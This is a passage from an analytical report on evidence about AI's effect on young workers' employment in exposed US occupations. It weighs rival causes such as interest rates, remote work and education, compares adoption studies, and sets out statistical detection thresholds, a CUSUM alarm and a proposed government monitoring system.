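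Researchers can also control for a rival explanation, which roughly means comparing occupations that are alike in that respect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with ADP's payroll records. The table shows employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. A value of −0.18 means growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth.

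| Control | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.193 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.174 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.185 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.059 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.051 |

The estimates in the first three rows are clearly distinguishable from zero. Among those that control for education, only −0.091 is even marginally significant.

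### Deterioration before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by Morgan Frank and a different group of colleagues, uses the same benefit records as his earlier test of exposure indices against unemployment, now covering January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations are normally 20% to 80% less likely to be on unemployment benefits than workers in unexposed ones. That advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared.

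Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the release. This is stronger evidence against AI as the cause than the early start of the rise, because AI improved and spread between 2023 and 2025, so its effect should have grown. Early 2022 was an unusual low point after the pandemic, and unemployment risk has only returned to about its pre-pandemic level.

The researchers also followed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles because benefit records miss new graduates. The classes of 2013 to 2020 entered highly exposed jobs at nearly identical rates in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered them at lower rates, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests the graduate job market was weak beyond AI-exposed work. However, the extra first-job pay in exposed occupations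 shrank by about 70% after the release, which points toward an AI effect, although the salaries are a data company's estimates.

A pre-trend shows that something besides ChatGPT was affecting these jobs, but AI could still have added to the damage later. November 2022 may be the wrong starting date. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, notes that only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024. He considers May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, a much better starting date. A study that dates AI's effects from 2022 risks attributing to AI a year or more of changes that had other causes.

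### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. *Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, reports that job postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April of that year and then fell sharply. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these industries are especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

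They also doubt that companies could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the employment decline the ADP study first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had already occurred by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered the data protection that large companies wanted, did not come out until that August. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but the New York Fed found a similar early fall in job postings.

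Their account also relies on the fact that a general hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group first. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or layoffs would reduce the number aged 22 to 25 by a quarter. Older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would age into them.

Tucker tested the interest-rate explanation across industries and found that those highly exposed to AI were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but not the sudden drop in hiring. The estimate covers only unexpected changes, so the full effect of higher rates might be larger.

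In the ADP data, controlling for interest-rate sensitivity barely changes the estimate. But this control is based on how occupations responded to monetary policy before 2020, mainly through goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 interest-rate increases affected software companies and banks.

Frank's team got a very different result for unemployment. Without an adjustment for interest rates, exposed occupations appear to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers allow interest rates to affect exposed occupations more than others, that effect is no longer statistically significant. But interest rates and AI use both rose after early 2022, and the data divide occupations into only 22 groups, so there is little information to separate the two effects.

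Falling interest rates provide a better test. If expensive borrowing had been holding back junior hiring, the gap should have begun to close once rates came down, but in ADP's records it was still widening in mid-2026.

### Remote work

Remote work may make junior staff less attractive to employers, because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from home. Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler put the rank correlation between the two exposures at 0.77.

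They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, then together in one equation. The figures below come from their comparison of occupations within states and give the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires for each standard deviation of exposure.

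| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |

The AI estimate shrinks because the separate regression attributes some of remote work's effect to AI:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with remote work included + remote-work estimate × overlap

Here, overlap is how many standard deviations remote-work exposure rises when AI exposure rises by one standard deviation. The published estimates imply an overlap of about 0.66, since −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.66) is about −1.35. Nearly 70% of the effect attributed to AI in the first regression is therefore reattributed to remote work.

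Lambert and Schindler also looked at actual remote work. They matched firms on both kinds of exposure, then compared those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. The junior share of hires and the share of postings open to people with little experience each fell by roughly one percentage point more at the firms that had advertised these jobs.

This is good evidence that remote work matters, but the comparison with AI was uneven because the remote-work score reflects what employers advertised, while the AI score is GPT-4's prediction about tasks. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone explains 14% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, while an index that also accounts for AI's cost and its productivity relative to workers explains almost 60%. When a regression includes two overlapping causes,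 the better-measured one can absorb some of the other's effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that it rarely changed the answer, but they simulated random errors, and real errors follow patterns, as when the law prevents AI from doing a task that it could do.

Adding Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work measure reduces the estimate from the ADP data only slightly. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people generally can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams use different records and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by job title and work history, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

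The remote-work and AI explanations may also be linked. Deming argues that remote work forced companies to turn informal office routines into tickets, shared documents and dashboards, which AI could then handle. He cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that adopted remote-work technology were later more likely to invest in AI. If Deming is right, an estimate of remote work's effect on jobs could include losses from AI use that remote work made possible.

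### The reversal of pandemic hiring

Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic, and postings for software developers peaked in early 2022. A change in American tax law that year also made developers more expensive, because firms had to deduct their salaries as research costs over five years instead of immediately. Either the end of the hiring boom or the tax change could have reduced junior hiring in exposed jobs even without AI.

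The ADP estimate hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations and falls only slightly when they leave out technology firms, so a slump in technology cannot be the whole explanation.

The pandemic also affected exposed occupations more widely. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the reversal of the pandemic gain, which was complete by late 2022. The other 17 points are a drop below the 2018–19 level, which a return to normal would not have caused.

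This division depends on treating 2018–19 as normal. It also provides little evidence about overhiring at technology companies, because the peak came in mid-2020, just after restaurants and shops had laid off large numbers of people. The peak therefore probably reflects losses in less exposed jobs more than office hiring.

The continued decline in employment since 2022 is also weaker evidence of a growing cause than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring can keep employment falling for years. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the decline from a cut made in 2022 would end by about 2026, when everyone who was in the group at the time of the cut would have turned 26.

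### Education

The share of workers with degrees is the only control that greatly reduces the ADP estimate, halving it from −0.18 to −0.09. The interpretation depends on why controlling for education reduces the estimate.

Education may be a confounder, meaning a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure. School and university closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Either would have reduced employment in exposed occupations even without AI, because those occupations employ more graduates. In that case, the smaller estimate is the better one.

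Education may instead be part of how AI affects employment. Language models are good at formal, written knowledge, which is what universities teach. If AI replaces junior staff whose main asset is that knowledge, job losses will be greatest in jobs that require degrees. Controlling for degrees would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, and the larger estimate, without that control, would be better.

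The data provide little basis for deciding whether AI or poorly prepared graduates caused the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so researchers cannot compare exposed graduate jobs with unexposed ones. But the gap also appears among jobs that few graduates do, so poor graduate preparation cannot easily explain all of it.

Frank's team found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered the most AI-exposed skills found jobs slightly faster than other graduates. This is some evidence against the idea that AI has made university knowledge less valuable, which should have hurt these graduates most. However, the difference was tiny, and students choose their own courses. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, which suggests a wider slowdown alongside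 whatever is affecting graduates specifically.

### Patterns that point to AI

Another approach is to look for effects that AI would have but other causes would not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers in the same occupations as a check. Higher interest rates or falling demand for accountancy should hurt accountants of all ages, yet workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, found a related pattern in Sweden, where the age mix within employers shifted after generative AI arrived without a corresponding fall in total demand for labour.

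Ordinary downturns affect age groups differently, which makes the age check less convincing. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite earlier research showing that young workers' progress up the job ladder depends more on the business cycle than older workers' does.

The other main evidence for an AI effect in the ADP study is that young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it as a complement. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. But Claude's users are not representative of the workforce, and Yin and Ogut (2026) found that estimates of the employment effect depend heavily on whose usage is measured. Switching the AI platform behind a usage measure changed their estimate by a factor of 1.9, and reweighting the usage data to match the actual workforce shrank estimates by 42% to 93%. Measures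 of consumer and business use of the same company's products gave effects in opposite directions. The automation result needs confirmation from other platforms before it can count as strong evidence.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Two insurers may employ the same kinds of clerks, and so be equally exposed to AI, even though only one uses it. Comparing such firms should isolate the effect of AI better than comparing clerks with electricians. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this approach promising, but they cite four problems identified by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink: firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, data on adoption are poor, firms may act before they adopt AI, and one firm's adoption also affects other firms.

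The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives put the figure at about 78% in November 2025. Part of the gap comes from differences in who was surveyed and how small firms were weighted. The wording of the question also affects the measured rate. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used it for bookkeeping could truthfully answer no. The Bureau now asks about any business function, so the same firm could be counted as a new adopter without having changed anything.

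Spending records avoid the problem of wording. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) used payments through Ramp, which processes company cards and bills, and matched 21,559 firms to career profiles. The paper counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. This measure would miss a company whose staff use free chatbots or pay for their own.

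Studies that measure adoption in different ways have reached conflicting results:

| Study | What makes a firm an adopter | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, United States | Advertises for someone to build generative AI into its work | Junior employment down about 9% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Encourages staff to use chatbots | Total hours changed by no more than 2% |
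| Bonin and colleagues, Denmark | Reports AI use in an official survey | Employment 11% further below its earlier trend |
| Kharazian and colleagues, United States | Pays AI suppliers for three months running | Employment up 10% at heavy spenders, no clear change at others |

Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level employment also rose at heavy spenders, by 12%. This does not show that AI creates junior jobs, because adopters already differed from other firms. In the year before adoption, the typical adopter grew by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted, and 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of the never-adopters. They therefore compared early adopters with firms that adopted later, whose previous growth was similar.

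A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff at the same time. Heavy spenders on AI averaged only 27 employees, and their employment already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms in three of the 11 months tested before adoption. The estimated employment gain reaches about 32% after 18 months, which is hard to attribute to AI spending of about $34 per employee a month.

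The method of classifying firms may add to the problem, since fast-growing firms could be classed as heavy spenders because of their growth. The researchers divided AI spending in the first three months by the number of staff before adoption. If a firm of ten hired five people in those months and bought software for all 15, its spending per original employee would be 50% higher than if it had hired no one.

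Economists sometimes address such selection by finding something that influences AI adoption but has no other effect on employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, uses firms' historical hiring links with universities. This method works only if those links affect jobs solely through AI. The data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly predate generative AI.

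Firms may also change their hiring before they adopt AI. If an insurer stops recruiting clerks in 2024 because it plans to install AI in 2025, a study that starts in 2025 will use the reduced hiring as its baseline and underestimate the loss. It is unclear how common this is. In an experiment that Frank's team cites, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but they did not change their hiring plans to match.

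Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can understate or overstate job losses, because adoption also affects employment at the other firms. Suppose two insurers each employ 100 clerks. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other, which shrinks to 80 clerks. The adopter keeps all 100, so adoption appears to protect jobs even though 20 have gone. If the adopter instead cuts ten clerks and the other firm hires them all, the comparison shows a gap of 20 jobs, because each move lowers one firm's count and raises the other's, although nobody is out of work.

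AI's role can be easier to trace in narrower outcomes, such as spending on freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens found that the companies most exposed to AI spent about three cents more on it for every dollar they cut from online freelance work. This is fairly direct evidence of substitution, but Stevens acknowledges that substitution does not necessarily reduce total employment.

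Linking adoption surveys to tax records would cover many more firms and follow workers who leave. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues match the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey for 2022 and 2023 to employees' W-2 tax forms, and they plan to add the Business Trends and Outlook Survey for 2024 and 2025. In their early results, exposed workers gained on average relative to others. The linked data would give researchers adoption and job histories for the same firms, but firms that choose AI would still differ in other ways from firms that do not.

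### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence is strong enough to reject large, economy-wide displacement by AI through mid-2026. Overall employment in exposed occupations has held up, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarises an executive survey in which about 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. It is also reasonably clear that young Americans' employment in exposed occupations has weakened, mainly because of reduced hiring, and that this extends beyond technology companies.

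AI has probably contributed to the decline, since no other proposed cause easily explains why young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that require neither a degree nor remote work. But the comparisons fall well short of showing that AI caused the whole decline or that the decline began with ChatGPT's release, and no current design reliably estimates AI's share. The ADP estimates alone range from 5 to 19 points depending on the sample and controls, and they would still include the effect of any unmeasured cause.

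Data from 2027 should help separate AI from other causes. By then, everyone who was 22 to 25 during the 2022 slowdown will have left that age group, so a single lasting cut in hiring that year could no longer widen the gap. If the gap stops growing, interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic boom will look like better explanations than AI. If it keeps growing, the cause is probably something that is still getting stronger, such as AI.

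## How large a job loss must be before the data show it

Unemployment, benefit claims and hiring fluctuate every month, so a real but small effect of AI can look like chance. Analysts will raise false alarms if they treat every rise in claims as displacement, but if they wait for an unmistakable rise, they will miss displacement while it is still small.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change that a data source can reliably distinguish from its normal fluctuation. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, which gives:

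minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in an estimate. Ignoring estimates smaller than 1.96 standard errors keeps false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect. But a real effect of exactly that size would be missed half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, the real effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

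### Young workers in the household survey

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, covers the whole country but includes few people in any one occupation. For an unemployment rate p in a simple random sample of n people, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The survey includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. With 35 of them and an unemployment rate of 5%, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, and one more unemployed respondent would raise the rate by 2.9 points. Unemployment among young developers would have to rise from 5% to nearly 30% for an analyst to detect the change between two separate samples of this size. Counting employed developers instead doesn't help much, because chance typically moves a count of 35 by about six, or 17%.

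The real survey is not a simple random sample, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives an adjusted formula:

standard error = √((α + βy) ÷ y × p × (100 − p))

Here p is a percentage, y is the number of people in the group nationally, and α and β are published values that reflect the survey's design. In the Bureau's example, 17.3% of 156 million employed people work part-time, with a standard error of 0.12 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 100,000 people.

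The Current Population Survey has become less precise over time. It samples 60,000 households, the same number as in 1981, although the population has since grown by 61%, according to the Bureau's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). Response rates have fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s in 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, and fewer than 50 changed answers could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

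A change of 0.1 percentage points is also about the most that the loss of young people's jobs in exposed occupations could have added to the national unemployment rate by September 2025, according to *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco). To reduce noise, Atkinson and Yamco grouped occupations into three exposure levels and averaged over 12 months. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) instead pooled programming-intensive occupations and found that their employment growth had slowed sharply since ChatGPT's release, more than slower growth in programmers' industries could explain. Pooling makes the survey usable, but the pooled data can't show whether young developers in particular are losing jobs.

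### What a finding of no effect rules out

Yale's Budget Lab used the same survey and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). A follow-up study that accounted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations reached a similar result. These findings are evidence against a large effect, but the size of effect they can rule out depends on the margin of error.

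In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison to find out how large a job loss it could rule out. They used surveys in which workers reported how much time they spent using generative AI and how much time it saved them, which was roughly 0.36 hours per hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The upper limit of their estimate was 3.9%, so the data could not exclude even this extreme case.

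Workers reported saving between 1.4% and 2.2% of all working hours. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, a workforce of about 160 million would lose between 2.2 and 3.5 million jobs. This range is a limit on what the survey can exclude, not an estimate of actual losses. It assumes that AI use rises in proportion to observed exposure, and Meng and Chen chose some of their settings after seeing the results.

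Unemployment gives a more sensitive test. In Anthropic's study, Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that they could detect a rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to unexposed workers. A doubling from 3% to 6%, comparable to the 2007–09 recession, should be easy to detect. In Meng and Chen's re-estimate, which uses newer data, the gap between the two groups grew by 0.21 points, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. The width of that interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about half a point.

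The most exposed quarter contains roughly 40 million workers, so a rise of half a point to one point in its unemployment rate means 200,000 to 400,000 more unemployed people. If each took three months to find work, employers would have to displace 65,000 to 130,000 people a month to keep unemployment that high. The job cuts that American employers publicly attributed to AI in 2026 averaged 13,000 a month. Even if all of them were real layoffs in the most exposed quarter, they would raise its unemployment rate by only about 0.1 points.

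The survey is no better at detecting reduced hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14% drop in young people's job finding in exposed occupations, which was only just statistically significant, so the standard error is about 7%. The true drop would have to be about 20% for the survey to detect it four times out of five.

### A layoff of 5,000 people in California

Benefit claims are a count rather than a sample, but they still fluctuate. Suppose Californian employers lay off 5,000 people from high-exposure occupations because of AI. If 58% of them file for benefits at an even pace over ten weeks, the calculation is:

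5,000 × 0.58 = 2,900 claims

2,900 ÷ 2.3 months ≈ 1,250 claims a month

California receives about 50,000 high-exposure claims a month, so the layoffs would raise them by 2.5%. The published three-month average would rise by at most 970, or 1.9%, because it spreads the 2,900 claims over three months.

California Policy Lab's September 2026 update reported that this average, before seasonal adjustment, had fallen by 2,300, or 4.4%, from 52,200 to 49,900. The seasonally adjusted average moved less, but its fall of 700 in October would still have offset most of the rise that 5,000 layoffs would have caused.

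The 58% comes from only six announced layoffs at large employers. If 30% of workers filed, as might happen when employers dismiss people one at a time, the increase would be about 650 claims a month, or 1.3%.

The same 5,000 layoffs are much easier to see when they are concentrated. The regional and industry shares in the table are hypothetical. The last row uses the roughly 100 claims a week that Hyman and colleagues counted at the six employers before those employers laid workers off.

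| Where the layoffs happen | Usual claims a month | Increase from 1,250 extra claims |
|---|---|---|
| Across the state | 50,000 | 2.5% |
| In a region with a tenth of the state's claims | 5,000 | 25% |
| In one industry with a fifth of that region's claims | 1,000 | 125% |
| At the six employers | 430 | 290% |

Claims from smaller groups also fluctuate more in percentage terms. If claims vary like random counts, a group a tenth of the size has about three times as much percentage noise. But the same layoffs cause a percentage increase ten times as large, so the increase still stands out about three times as clearly.

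This only helps if displacement is concentrated and the detailed data arrive in time. If 5,000 small firms each dismissed one bookkeeper, no region or industry would show a spike. Hyman and colleagues' industry figures ended in mid-2025, although their statewide figures ran to May 2026. The Lab also withholds very small counts to protect confidentiality.

### Searching many subgroups

Testing more groups creates more chances for a false alarm. California's tracker shows 49 groups: 14 regions, 20 industries, four age bands, two genders, five racial and ethnic groups and four levels of education. If an analyst tested each group every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a typical month would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed. If the groups were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would be 92%.

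Hyman and colleagues found that high-exposure claims rose in similar proportions across most racial and ethnic groups, but claims from Asian workers rose by more than 25% by July 2023 and stayed high. Asian workers may have been more likely to work in the technology industry, which was cutting staff, or the difference may be partly due to chance. An analyst who noticed this difference only after checking every group should demand stronger evidence than one who had predicted it. The Bay Area result is more convincing in this respect because there was good reason to expect AI to affect jobs there early.

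A common correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 14 regions, each test would have a false-alarm rate of 0.36% instead of 5%, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 2.8 to about 3.8 standard errors. A government that tests every region can therefore reliably detect only larger job losses in any one of them. It can avoid some of this increase by choosing in advance a few regions and industries to test.

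### Speed and certainty

Seasonal adjustment removes the usual yearly pattern, such as the summer peak in claims. It can change the direction of a result, as it did for California's high-exposure claims in September 2026. The adjustment relies on data from previous years, but California's claims data go back only to 2017 and include the pandemic, so analysts have few normal Septembers to use.

Moving averages reduce noise but delay detection. Averaging three independent months would cut the standard error by 42%, but the household survey benefits less because it interviews many of the same people in successive months. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics example for Black employment, a three-month average cuts the standard error by only 14%. The overlap makes estimates of month-to-month change more precise, but it also complicates significance tests. The Bureau's *Understanding Standard Errors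 (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* warns against using the published standard errors to compare estimates less than 17 months apart.

Changes also take longer to detect when the data are less precise. Twenty years ago, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could use the household survey to detect a 0.18-point change in the national unemployment rate from one month to the next. It now needs two months of data to be as confident. Interruptions to the survey make this worse. There are no survey data for October 2025, and the Bureau reports that a change in weighting made the standard error for November's unemployment rate 6% larger than usual.

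Initial figures can also change. California's counts may shift as the state processes late and amended claims. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that experts who use the national jobs report find it less useful for timely decisions because of occasional large revisions.

Wage records are more reliable than the household survey but take longer to appear. Those released in the third quarter of 2026 ended in December 2025. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured how much young workers' employment had fallen in exposed industries relative to other industries, after subtracting the same difference for older workers. The fall was about 16% in wage records from 21 states, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 24%. A similar comparison of occupations in the household survey gave 12%, but the estimate shrank to 2% and lost statistical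 significance when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

Even a precise estimate can produce a false alarm about AI. Meng and Chen found falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI, and an alarm based on this measure would have gone off both times. The recent fall was unusual compared with periods without a downturn, but not compared with those recessions.

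### A test that adds up small signals

Several slightly high months in a row are more suspicious than any one of them. A sequential test called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

- z_t is how far this month's claims are above their expected level, in standard deviations.
- k is an allowance subtracted each month, so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up.
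- S_t is the running total, which cannot fall below zero.
- The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold, h.

The following run is illustrative and does not use the California Policy Lab's method. Suppose seasonally adjusted high-exposure claims average 50,000 a month with a standard deviation of 1,250. The three-month average would typically move by about 600 between updates, close to the 700 reported for October. The allowance k is 0.5 and the threshold h is 3. From month 3, displacement adds about 1,250 claims a month, as it would if employers laid off another 5,000 people every ten weeks.

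| Month | Claims | z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,500 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 49,000 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 51,500 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 50,750 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 52,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 51,000 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 51,250 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 51,750 | 1.4 | 3.6 (alarm) |

No month is 1.96 standard deviations above normal, so testing each month separately would find nothing. The CUSUM signals in the sixth month of displacement, after about 13,000 layoffs. A single round of 5,000 layoffs would not trigger a signal on average, because the extra claims would stop after ten weeks, with the CUSUM total at only about 1.2.

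The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. These approximate averages assume that monthly fluctuations are independent and follow a normal distribution:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect 1,250 extra claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months |

Raising h from 3 to 5 delays detection by four months but makes false alarms about eight times rarer. That could be worthwhile for a state monitoring many places. If California ran a separate test for each of its 14 regions, it would get a false alarm somewhere every eight or nine months with h at 3, compared with every five or six years with h at 5.

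Real claims would probably produce more false alarms than the table shows, because bad months for the economy often follow one another. Using the three-month average in the test would also increase false alarms, since each average shares two months with the one before. A CUSUM also detects a rise without identifying its cause, so the technology layoffs of 2023 could have set it off. A low threshold makes sense if an alarm only prompts a closer look at the data, but not if it automatically releases money.

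### How the sources compare

The table combines these estimates with the earlier findings on each source. The thresholds are approximate, and those for claims use the illustrative standard deviation of 1,250.

| Source | When data appear | Layoffs it can detect | Reduced hiring it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | About 60 days before the job loss | A single layoff above the legal threshold, often 50 people at one site | None |
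| Job postings | Within days | None | A lasting fall in an occupation's postings, with no established threshold |
| California's claims tracker | About two weeks after the month ends | About 14,000 at once across the state, far fewer at one employer | None |
| Monthly household survey | Early the next month | Enough to add 200,000 to 400,000 unemployed people in the most exposed quarter of workers | A drop of about 20% in young people's job finding |
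| ADP's payroll records | About two months later | Cannot separate layoffs from quits | A 19% gap is clear before controls, but a 5% gap after controls is not |
| Quarterly wage records | At least six months later | Cannot separate layoffs from quits | A relative fall of about 12% in young workers' employment |

California has roughly a ninth of the country's jobs, so 14,000 layoffs there would correspond to about 125,000 nationally if AI affected every state equally. A national version of the tracker would probably be more sensitive to sudden layoffs than the household survey, and sensitive enough to catch a white-collar recession early.

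Reduced hiring is harder to detect. Job postings reflect changes quickly but unreliably, and the payroll and wage records can confirm a decline only once it is large. If employers cut their recruitment of young people by 5%, none of these sources would reliably show it within a year.

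## What monitoring system a government would need

A government would have to combine several sources, because no single one is enough. Benefit claims, payrolls and job postings would show quickly where something had changed, and wage records would confirm it later. Adoption surveys and investigations would help establish whether AI was the cause.

Most of the data a US monitoring system would need already exist. Beech's August 2026 inventory for Equitable Growth lists the federal sources and who holds them, and describes the data as fragmented, often late and difficult to link. It leaves recommendations to two later briefs. Equitable Growth's *An economic statistical agenda for the next presidential administration and U.S. Congress* (November 2026) argues for rescuing the statistical system and developing new measures. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), for the Economic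 Innovation Group, makes 11 more specific recommendations, most of which would extend existing surveys or link existing records.

### The parts and who holds them

| Part | Who holds the data | What gives access | What is missing | When results could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | State workforce agencies | State agreements and federal reporting rules | Detailed occupation codes that match across states | Monthly, two weeks later |
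| Job postings | National Labor Exchange | An existing research hub | Jobs that employers never advertise online | Daily |
| Payroll files | ADP and its competitors | The company's consent | A binding contract, and firms that closed | Monthly, two months later |
| New-hire reports | Federal child support office | An act of Congress | Permission to use them, and occupation | Monthly, about a month later |
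| Linked wage records | States and the Census Bureau | Agreements between them | Occupation, hours and location in most states | Quarterly, 4–6 months later |
| AI adoption | Census Bureau | Its own survey powers | How much firms use AI, and a routine link to their workers | Every two weeks or yearly |
| Causes of layoffs | Nobody | A new law | Investigators and a random sample | About three months after a layoff enters the sample |

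Collecting better data on unemployment claims would require the least new legislation. States must already file reports with the Labor Department to receive federal money for running their benefit systems, so the department could probably add initial claims by detailed occupation to those reports. States would all have to use the same modern occupation codes. An insurance clerk's claim would then be assigned the correct exposure score of 0.83 instead of the 0.53 for the broader occupational group.

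A government could get job postings from the National Labor Exchange instead of buying data from a company with proprietary methods. State workforce agencies run the exchange with an employers' association, and its research hub already combines postings with the official turnover survey to estimate monthly openings.

A government would need a contract for payroll data because ADP showed in 2025 that it could cut off even the Federal Reserve. A useful contract would run for several years and require the payroll company to give at least six months' notice before it stopped supplying data. The data would cover firms that close or change payroll companies, and include each firm's tax identifier so that the Census Bureau could match the firms to its own list of employers. Statisticians could then reweight the sample to represent the country and see which firms had adopted AI. Buying from two payroll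 companies would cost more but leave the government less dependent on either.

The new-hire reports could fill the largest gap, the lack of a fast measure of reduced hiring. Goldschlag recommends combining them with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to get timely counts of hires by age, industry and place. Most of March's hires would be on file by late April, at least three months before the wage records for that quarter become usable. The reports are also a full count rather than a sample. If exposed industries hired 100,000 young people a month, a 5% fall would be 5,000 people, while random variation would be around 300. Seasonal swings and the business cycle would still make the result harder to interpret, but the household survey could not detect a change that small.

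Wage records would need to include occupation, hours and work location. Goldschlag wants occupation added to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, so that anyone could see which kinds of job are growing or shrinking in each industry. According to Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could too*, officials in Washington state already use hours to measure pay rates more accurately, and officials in Indiana use location to decide where to invest. But states that use federal administrative funds to collect the extra fields may not be able to make them mandatory. Congress could remove that obstacle and require the same occupation codes in every state.

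### Measuring adoption and cause

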